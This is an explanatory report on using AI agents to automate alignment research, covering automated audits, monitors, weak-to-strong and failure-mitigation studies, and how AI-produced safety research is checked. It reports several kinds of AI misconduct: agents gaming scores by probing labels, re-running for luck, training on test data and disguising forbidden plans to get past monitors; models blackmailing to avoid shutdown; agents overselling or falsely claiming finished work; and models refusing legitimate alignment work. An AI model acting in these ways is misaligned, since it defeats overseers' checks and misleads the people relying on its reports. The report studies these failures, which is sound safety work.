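| Work out what a pattern inside a model represents | Partly fuzzy | Normal science | Empirical | Mostly research |
| Prove that an oversight method has a certain property | Crisp | Normal science | Conceptual | Research |
| Design a test for deception | Fuzzy | Mostly conceptual | Conceptual | Research |
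| Write the overall safety assessment for the next model | Fuzzy | Conceptual | Conceptual | Research |

The classifications disagree most about proof. Cotton-Barratt expects conceptual work to be hard to automate because it gives no reliable signal of progress, but people can check a proof step by step. They can't check in the same way whether the theorem was worth proving.

Choosing an honesty score worth raising is a less clearly defined task than raising it. Cotton-Barratt warns that developers might become better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment. Training a system to raise the best available score could then produce a worse system than training it according to the developers' best judgement.

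Even crisp work involves fuzzy decisions. A commenter on Leike's post points out that a model writing a new codebase makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to show a researcher, and nobody has time to check them all.

Africa lists five properties that determine how soon AI takes over a task: how easily people can check the output, how well they have specified the task, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the task combines. Retraining a model against a fixed test does well on nearly all of these. Every classification puts an overall safety assessment among the more difficult tasks, in large part because it does badly on nearly all five properties.

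### Auditing how models behave

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool for running automated audits like the ones behind Leike's alignment results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A researcher starts by describing a scenario in ordinary language. In one of Anthropic's examples, an AI system advises the clients of a wealth-management firm and learns from a file that an update tomorrow will make it favour risky investments, because they earn the firm higher fees. An AI auditor then plays the firm's partner, makes up the client files and talks to the model under test. If the model refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach.

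Afterwards a second AI system, the judge, picks out quotations from the transcript and then scores it on 36 scales, including deception of the user and self-preservation. Anthropic found that judges invented far fewer details when they had to collect quotations first. Researchers then read the transcripts with the most interesting scores and revise the scenario.

In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on each of 14 models. Five AI models took turns as the auditor and the judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. Anthropic also used Petri to rebuild an experiment on how far models rely on their written reasoning. The rebuild took about 15 minutes, while building the original by hand had taken more than an afternoon, though the researchers already knew what they wanted to build the second time.

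People still need to invent the scenarios, because Anthropic found current models poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch, though good at turning one scenario into many variations. The resulting conversations also contain clues that they are artificial. When the auditors played human users, they used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in a large collection of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and Anthropic thinks this made some of Sonnet 4.5's scores look slightly too good.

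Searching transcripts for misconduct works much the same way whether they come from real use or from training. The researcher supplies the transcripts and a description of what to look for, and the AI system returns scores and quoted passages. Leike says Claude now does most of the transcript reading in Anthropic's alignment research.

People checking this work need to read some of the transcripts the judge passed, or they won't see what it missed. AI judges also have biases. GPT-5 gave models from OpenAI, its own developer, lower misalignment scores than the other judges did, and o4-mini tended to give the lowest or highest possible score. Anthropic recommends comparing a judge with human reviewers on a representative sample, and using its scores to compare models rather than to measure how often they misbehave.

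In one of Anthropic's case studies, people decided what to investigate and Petri made the tests quick to run. While reading Petri's transcripts, researchers noticed that models sometimes reported their employers for wrongdoing. They thought of four factors that might explain this and used Petri to vary each one. In one version, a company was secretly dumping water that its own documents described as clean and safe, and some models still tried to report it. Since there was no wrongdoing to report, the models seemed to be responding partly to how the story was set up.

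Audits can also lead to direct alignment work. In tests, most early-2025 models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike reports that an Anthropic team made new training data to address this kind of behaviour, and that it fell to essentially zero in the company's tests from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

### Interpretability and proof

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out how a model's internal activity produces its answers. Much of the work is repetitive once the method is chosen. One common tool, a *sparse autoencoder*, separates that activity into patterns that may each represent something recognisable, such as a city or a mistake in code. Africa classifies training a sparse autoencoder with given settings as work that AI systems are already taking over.

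Deciding what a pattern represents is more open-ended. An AI system can examine the texts in which the pattern appears and suggest a description. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress the pattern and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the description. This work is normal science in Carlsmith's sense, because a wrong description should eventually lead to a wrong prediction. He thinks a huge amount of automated interpretability would plausibly help people judge which AI systems to trust, though he isn't sure how much it would help.

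AI systems can look for formal proofs of precise statements that researchers supply. If a system writes its proof in a suitable formal language, software can check every step. A person still has to check that the statement captures the safety property they care about. For example, a proof that a debate between two AI systems leads an honest judge to the truth is useful only to the extent that its assumptions about the judge are realistic.

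In March 2026, Africa tentatively expected AI to take over well-defined mathematical work six to twelve months after well-defined experiments. The best model then solved 37.5% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. By September, a model had solved nearly all of a corrected set of those problems, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated. The delay now looks shorter than Africa expected, at least for problems that are already precisely stated.

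### Control work

In control work, AI systems mostly watch other AI systems. A monitor receives an agent's instructions and actions and estimates how suspicious they are. The developer can then block an action or send it to a person for review. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* also describes monitors that read an agent's internal activity and detectors that flag anything unusual, including behaviour that nobody thought to look for. People can inspect the flagged cases and use them to improve the monitor.

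A monitor runs as a pipeline. Research agents are fairly well suited to improving monitors, because people can plant known misconduct and count how much of it a monitor catches. That count is weak evidence of how well the monitor catches kinds of misconduct that nobody planted.

In an incident review, an AI system can go through the logs, put events in order and look for similar cases, and investigators can check its account against the original records. Finding the relevant events is easier to automate than deciding what caused them and what to change.

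In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of some failed research runs and asked it to improve the agents' set-up. Fable 5 made broad changes based on a single example, and none seemed to address the main problems.

For security hardening, AI systems search code and settings for weaknesses, suggest repairs and test them. Engineers decide which repairs to accept. They can usually tell whether a repair fixed a known weakness, but it's much harder to tell whether the search missed one.

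### Writing and running experiments

Leike reports that Claude writes almost all the code for Anthropic's alignment research, which people mostly wrote by hand at the start of 2025. Claude can also run standard tests and routine training mostly on its own. The researcher describes the experiment, Claude writes and runs the code, and the researcher checks the results.

In an informal poll in late 2025, managers on Anthropic's alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If they were right about the trade, the tools made each remaining person at least 11–33% more productive. This evidence is weak and nearly a year old, but it provides one of the few estimates specific to safety research, and the estimated gain is far smaller than the speed-ups in the earlier examples.

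Researchers have to check an agent's work as well as its report of that work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that AI systems oversell what they have done, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. They do this mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. Refusals are a more mundane obstacle. Africa reports that researchers at AISI have found Claude too ready to refuse alignment work.

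### Giving agents a whole research question

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could also decide how to answer a research question. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The human researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a *shadow evaluation*.

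One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. It came from a paper co-written by AISI researchers, and Africa was one of the question's graders. The other question was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data that no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate budget for chips and full web access.

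The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

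On a scale from 1 to 6, reviewers scored the personas paper 2 and the other paper 1, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to the reviewers' own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them after weak results and settled for something less interesting.

The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring approaches but chose one after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

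The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. Across 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed better data or a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The runs did produce a few useful things. The personas agent found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misaligned more broadly, a finding its reviewers considered potentially interesting. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results to get a better review. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agents, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five. But in one run, the agent saved an access token (a kind of password)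 in its code repository.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Some members of the core team also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But AI reviewers that saw only the finished papers made many of the same criticisms, so the human reviewers' preferences probably don't explain the rejections.

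Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own agent software. The result was similar, although this agent found a realistic dataset and spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and the team plans to test some of them. The team couldn't include Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

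The agents made a few important decisions badly but did the engineering between those decisions well. A researcher who checked in after five hours could have told the personas agent that its data was too narrow and sent it back to explore. Nobody tested how much this would have helped, but it seems a more natural way to use such agents than leaving them alone for six days. Agents also do much better when people give them a score to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents such a score, and the agents outperformed human researchers on one alignment problem.

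### What still needs people

Models seem to be better at producing research ideas than at choosing between them. Leike reports that every new Claude model since early 2025 has passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team uses for research. But *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, while the estimated agreement between humans was 77%. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is hard to distinguish from luck.

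As of November 2026, AI systems do most of the work of writing research code, running standard tests, simulating conversations for audits and giving transcripts a first read. People check samples and investigate anything that looks wrong. AI systems also help with new scenarios, interpretability, proofs, incident review and security, where a person usually sets the problem or interprets the result. People still choose the research questions, design the tests, decide when to abandon an approach and write the overall safety assessment, even when they use AI for drafts and suggestions.

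Leike says that decisions requiring taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his field spends on research. Suppose they take 5%. If AI made everything else instantaneous, research could go 20 times as fast, well above the 6.7-fold speed-up needed in the earlier example. But if people also spent 15% of the original time checking the agents' work, the limit would fall to five times the original speed, and the programme would not finish in time.

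## What happened when AI agents ran alignment experiments themselves?

In two studies from 2026, AI agents outperformed human researchers on alignment problems with a numerical score. Both came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers working on AI safety. In April, a team of agents found better ways for a strong model to learn from a weaker one. In August, agents retrained small models to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, and one agent came close to matching Anthropic's own alignment training of a large model on one set of tests. Many of the agents' methods also worked on tests they hadn't seen, but one of the April methods made no measurable difference when researchers tried it on a production model. In both studies, some agents cheated, and the conditions of the comparison with people favoured the agents.

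### Learning from a weaker teacher

People who supervise a system smarter than themselves will sometimes give it wrong feedback. Researchers study this problem with *weak-to-strong supervision*. A small, weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, some incorrectly. They then train a stronger model on those labels and check whether it has learned the task or only the weak model's mistakes.

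Suppose the weak teacher can pick the better of two chatbot replies 60% of the time. The strong student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels, but it reaches only 65% when it trains on the teacher's. It has gained five of the 20 points between the teacher's accuracy and its own ceiling, so its *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is 0.25:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

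A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if every label had been correct.

Wen and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research on the task of choosing the better reply, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. In the example above, a PGR of 0.23 would raise the student's accuracy to 64.6%, and 0.97 would raise it to 79.4%. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

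Some of the winning ideas were simple. One agent trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps. This gave a PGR of 0.68, almost three times the best human result. Another agent kept only the examples that fitted best with how the strong model already grouped similar texts, and reached 0.75. Wen and colleagues call that idea alien but found most of the others intuitive. They also spent far less time understanding and checking the methods than they would have needed to invent them. This supports Leike's claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it, at least for a problem where the score provides much of the evaluation.

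People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools, which helped a lot. Anthropic reports that without different starting points the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still got almost three times the human score. Prescribing a fixed workflow made the agents perform worse, because it rushed them into full experiments before they had tried small ones.

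Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, said that people's only meaningful role in the study was proposing research directions. That seems to understate what they did, since they also chose the problem, built the scoring system and had to keep repairing it as the agents found ways around it.

### Whether the April methods worked elsewhere

The agents developed their methods on chat replies. Wen and colleagues then applied two of the best to mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed themselves to adjust only the settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

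The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical write-up, the method had a PGR of 0.78, well below the record of 0.97. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how the best method would perform at that scale.

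The method that failed estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong, partly from how strongly the untrained student prefers one reply to the other. In the Sonnet 4 trial, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences too crudely, by asking for a single letter, A or B. The Decoder ran the story under a headline about the results vanishing in production. One trial of one method can't show that the others would fail too, but the only evidence from a production model is negative.

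The experiment also differs from the problem it is meant to represent, because people supervising a superhuman system wouldn't have the correct answers. The student never trained on correct labels, but the scoring server used them, and the agents could submit as often as they liked. Over 800 hours, the agents used those scores to decide which methods to keep. The approach can help human supervisors only if methods found on tasks with known answers also work on tasks whose answers are unknown.

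Anthropic hopes the agents will find a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects, which researchers could then use to train agents on fuzzier tasks, such as judging how to scope a research project. The mathematics result is encouraging. The coding result is less so, because a method that recovers half the gap on one new subject may recover much less on a harder one.

### How the April agents cheated

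On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, some agents ran the code against tests to see whether it worked. Others grouped the solutions by the AI model that had probably written them and learned which models were more often correct.

For any test question with two possible answers, an agent could find the correct one by changing only that answer and checking whether its score went up. The agents used this to extract the labels of the five questions they were least sure about. They also trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one.

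Wen and colleagues had worked hard to remove shortcuts from the data, but they had predicted none of these. When they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully but cheated in the same ways.

Researchers often check for shortcuts by testing a method on data that differs from the training data. Here that check failed for mathematics and coding, because the shortcuts also worked on the different data. The team therefore developed the methods on chat replies, which were harder to game, and saved mathematics and coding for later tests. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

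### Training models out of ten bad habits

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a task much closer to what companies do before they release a model. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 retrained small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to misbehave less. The researchers later narrowed the title to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that people already know how to describe and measure.

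| Failure | What the model does wrong | Test the agents never saw |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output | Tasks where the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | New text-adventure games |
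| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | New occupations and scenes with two people |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Cases under a different regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing the task | Games that set reward against ethics |
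| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Their work went through the following steps:

1. **Survey.** Before the five started, four other agents searched the literature and wrote a shared guide to earlier methods, with enough detail to reproduce them.
2. **Proposal.** Each agent read the guide and the results so far, ranked a few ideas and wrote a short paper about its favourite. The paper gave the method and the reasons for it. The agent couldn't edit it after seeing the result, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.
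3. **Code check.** One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected any method that did something materially different from its description.
4. **Training.** The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. **Scoring.** A separate program ran the tests and returned only overall scores. The agent never saw the test questions.
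6. **Sharing.** The result and the code went to a forum and a leaderboard that all five agents could read, and the next round began.

The April agents had submitted answers, but the agents in this study submitted a trained model, so they could not change one answer and watch how the score changed.

### Why the scores use a geometric mean

For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

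share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test where 1 is perfect has closed half the distance to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five of these tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the distance closed. With three tests, that is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together.

Suppose one method closes half the distance on all three tests, while another closes 90% on two and 5% on the third. The second has the higher ordinary average (0.62 to 0.50), but the first has the higher geometric mean (0.50 to 0.34). A method that fails to improve on just one test gets an overall score of zero, so an agent couldn't win by mastering one test and neglecting the others.

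When Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single prompt-injection test, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other tests that weren't used for scoring, it closed only 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%). In a larger experiment with jailbreaks, three teams each improved the score on their own test, but almost none of the improvement carried over to the other tests.

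### What the August agents achieved

Scores rose on all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on tests the agents had never seen, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand tries if training had made no difference. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in Petri audits they reduced the bad behaviour for almost every failure.

The improvement varied a lot. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score. The paper gives 82% for the deception method it describes in detail, perhaps because the researchers chose that method from the top few by its results on the unseen test. For sycophancy, the best score was only 26%.

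Most of the benefit came early. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different places on the leaderboard. In the audits for deception, where 10 is the worst score, the untrained model got 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard got 5.4 and the winner got 5.7. For prompt injection, the three scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Four methods per failure are too few to be sure, but going from the middle of the leaderboard to the top seems to have raised benchmark scores much more than it reduced the failures an auditor would notice.

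The researchers also ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and used audits to score all ten dimensions of bad behaviour together. Fixing one problem rarely made another much worse. But the easiest way to make a model look safer was to have it refuse more requests, including harmless ones, which made it less useful. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, more than twice as high, but was rejected because it made the model refuse too much. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on that model.

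### How the agents compared with people

For their human comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety. Each had written a paper about at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The team turned each idea into working code, trained the model three times and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

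The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the chips, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted a written plan and never saw how it scored, while the agents could try something, look at the result and try again. The winning method was the best of roughly 150. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. The score was a geometric mean, so failing to improve on a single test was enough to make it zero. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem quickly.

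The two best ideas for reducing deception, one from the human researcher and one from an agent, were both to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked neutrally. The agent added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. Anthropic puts the human result for deception at 20%. Since the two methods shared their main idea, much of the agents' lead probably came from the chance to test and refine their methods.

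The April comparison had a similar flaw, because the two researchers tuned existing methods while the nine agents were free to invent new ones. Neither study tested what a good researcher could do with the same number of experiments.

### Whether human direction helped

Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In another experiment, on jailbreaks, five agents started from five different human ideas, but the extra variety this gave the team disappeared within about 20 methods. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these.

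Different starting points helped a great deal in the April study, but those were vague hints. The August agents had to implement detailed plans faithfully before changing anything, which may explain the different result. Wen and colleagues had also found that starting from a pool of specific ideas written by Claude made their agents perform worse. The August result is better supported, because the April comparison involved only one team of nine with hints and one without.

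The result is also limited because the August agents without a human idea still began with a survey of human research. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which built on a method people had published in 2023. The experiment therefore tested who should choose the research direction, not whether agents could manage without human ideas.

People may matter more in deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people are still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. In the August study, people did this work themselves. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 of the model's responses to check that the labels were right and that the test provoked the behaviour in question.

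### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of the August experiments, a strong model trained much weaker ones. A company that wants AI systems to align their successors will need weaker models to train stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release.

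Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. Solutions were scored with Petri audits covering all ten failures, and the team rejected any solution that made any of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the distance to an ideal audit result. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%.

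This is the most interesting result in either study for anyone who wants AI systems to align their successors, but it should also be read with the most caution. It comes from a single early run. The winning solution was the best of more than 50 on the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so some of the 65% may be luck or a good fit to quirks of the audit. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than the model it was aligning (156 versus 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index), and nobody yet knows what would happen with a gap of 20 points.

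### Cheating in the August study

After each run, Claude Sonnet 5 read the full record of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, in sections and rated how suspicious it looked. Claude Opus 4.8 then read every suspicious record in full. This process confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%).

In 26 of the 39 cases, an agent ran the same method again to try for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents made training data that copied the format of the tests while trying to get it past the monitor. In eight, they disguised a forbidden plan to get it approved. Some cases fell into more than one group. Re-running was the only tactic that ever worked. One re-run reached the top three for its failure, but none became a method that the researchers reported.

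Cheating probably succeeded less often partly because of better design, since the August agents had no access to test questions and monitors read their code before training. But the 39 cases are only those that Claude models caught among other Claude models, so the count would exclude any agent that hid its cheating well. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

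Other groups have found similar behaviour. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes PostTrainBench, where agents had to improve a small model's score on a given test. Some trained the model on the test itself, and some downloaded a model that somebody else had already trained to follow instructions. *BAITBENCH* found far fewer reports of cheating in *autoresearch*, a popular open-source project with a related task, and attributes this to clearer instructions and a better-organised set-up.

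*Can LLM Agents Automate Reinforcement Learning for Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes an agent that improved a speech generator and cut its bad outputs from 13.4% to 6.1%. Data that was supposed to stay hidden leaked through a route the rules didn't cover, and a change the agent made to the training objective inflated one of its own measures by up to 56%. The paper concludes that agents can automate this kind of training only as far as the scoring system measures what people want.

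This work is similar to the two Anthropic studies but does not replicate them. No outside group appears to have repeated either one, although Wen and colleagues released their code and data so that others could.

### How much luck is in the best score

Both studies report the best of many attempts, which makes the result look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods each had a score that was typically off by three points in either direction, the highest score would be about eight points too high through luck alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The results on unseen tests and in the Petri audits are more trustworthy than the leaderboard scores because the agents didn't use those results to choose methods.

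Agents might also find methods that exploit quirks of the scoring data without improving the model in general. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested this by having one agent develop a training method and describe it very briefly to a second agent, which had no access to the scoring data. If the method depended on quirks of that data, the short description would leave them out and the second agent would get worse results. The second agent could mostly reproduce the first agent's performance, so the methods were fairly general. But when researchers gave the agents direct access to the scoring data and pushed them hard to exploit it, the agents did so, and the resulting gains disappeared when the second agent worked from the short description.

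The same paper suggests a safeguard in which the scoring system tells agents only whether a method is an improvement, without giving a number. The agents did almost as well with this feedback, which leaks much less about the test data than the unlimited exact scores the April agents received.

### What the capability check let through

A model can become safer by becoming less capable overall. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions, and disqualified it if its score was clearly below the original model's. But each test had only 200 to 300 questions, which left the scores so uncertain that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear.

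Knowledge scores didn't drop for eight of the ten winning methods. Mathematics scores fell by ten points for the reward-hacking method and by five for the social-bias method. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of those instruction-following drops could be chance, but it's hard to explain all ten that way. A company would notice if its model became that much worse at doing what customers asked, and it might reasonably decide the fix wasn't worth it.

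More test questions would make the check stricter with little extra effort. The studies so far show that agents can reduce bad behaviour without ruining a small model, but not that they can do so without making it any less capable.

### Problems without a quick score

In both studies, every problem had a score that agents could raise. Other failures have no benchmark, either because nobody has noticed them or because they were too minor in earlier models to measure, though they may become dangerous in later ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that where people can't reliably judge the work, agents' errors could go undetected and leave everyone falsely confident.

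Slow tests are another difficulty, even where a score exists. The August agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each training run lasted only half an hour. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each test took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days to test 150 methods. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed, so agents can run the slow tests only on the most promising ideas.

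## How can people tell whether AI-produced safety research is right?

People can check AI-produced research fairly well when they can rerun an experiment or follow a proof step by step. They have much more trouble judging what a large body of results implies about an unreleased model, which a company needs to do before releasing it. Reading the agents' logs helps, and having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge helps in some conditions. But nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from questions with known answers. Deliberate sabotage would make the research harder to check, but even AI systems with no hidden objective could mislead people by making mistakes that nobody notices.

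### How honest research could give false confidence

Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at AISI make this argument in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They imagine a company using copies of its current model, together with human researchers, to study the next one. The research ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate from all the evidence of how likely the next model is to be scheming. The company needs that estimate to be low and calibrated, meaning that if it put the risk at 2% for each of 100 models, about two should turn out to be scheming. If the next model will help study its own successor, the company also has to judge whether people will be able to check the next model's research.

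Since researchers can't safely test a very capable model's alignment directly, they measure *alignment proxies*, such as scores on honesty tests, patterns inside the model, or how well a technique works on a weaker model trained to misbehave. Someone then has to decide how much can be inferred about the new model from each proxy.

Someone also has to combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues think people get both of these judgements wrong in systematic ways, and that AI systems trained on people's ratings will learn the same mistakes. Whole fields can go wrong like this, as when most nineteenth-century physicists believed, on little evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to give up the idea, and nobody had come to harm in the meantime. But an AI company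 with an over-optimistic safety assessment may discover its mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that a company might have a lot of convincing research and not realize that it has failed to align its next model. A company that knows it has failed can at least stop.

Their argument is weaker for misbehaviour that appears early and does little damage. Anthropic, for example, found its fix for blackmail through ordinary trial and error. The argument is strongest for a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do something irreversible. Nobody knows how many failures will be of that kind, and people could get that estimate wrong too.

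### Why AI mistakes may be harder to catch

Human researchers make mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that reviewers will find AI researchers' mistakes harder to catch.

Training tends to remove the mistakes that people notice. Suppose an AI system makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers can spot 80 of them. If developers train it on the reviewers' ratings until those 80 disappear, its work improves. But reviewers who then find nothing wrong still can't tell whether the work contains any of the other 20 kinds. Human researchers also want to please reviewers, but nobody has trained them so intensively to do it.

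AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might write a test for scheming and save it in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not check the file names. Models can tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could recognise a test from details that no human reviewer would check.

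Copies of the same model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides some evidence of this. In the study, 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The points raised by two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers.

AI systems can also produce research faster than people can read it. *FARS* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that wrote 166 machine-learning papers in 417 hours, for about $1,120 each. Thirteen of the papers were on AI safety and alignment. The developers chose 88 experienced volunteers to review the papers. About three weeks later, 55 had written at least one review, and 26 papers still had none. Reviewers facing such a backlog are likely to miss more errors. The more studies a safety assessment uses,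 the harder it also is to trace how they depend on each other.

Finally, aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that no human can follow. This reason matters least for now, because human experts should be able to follow most of the research that roughly human-level AI systems produce.

People invented the "performance gap recovered" score that the April agents tried to raise. If agents start to invent such measures, some of their mistakes will spread further, because a flaw in a measure affects every study that uses it.

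Bowkis and colleagues haven't measured how much harder AI mistakes are to catch, and they accept that many current ones are relatively easy to spot. For example, they cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. Anyone can discover such failures by running the code properly. Nobody knows how many subtler errors get through, because people can only count the ones they catch.

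### Ten reassuring studies

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten papers fails.

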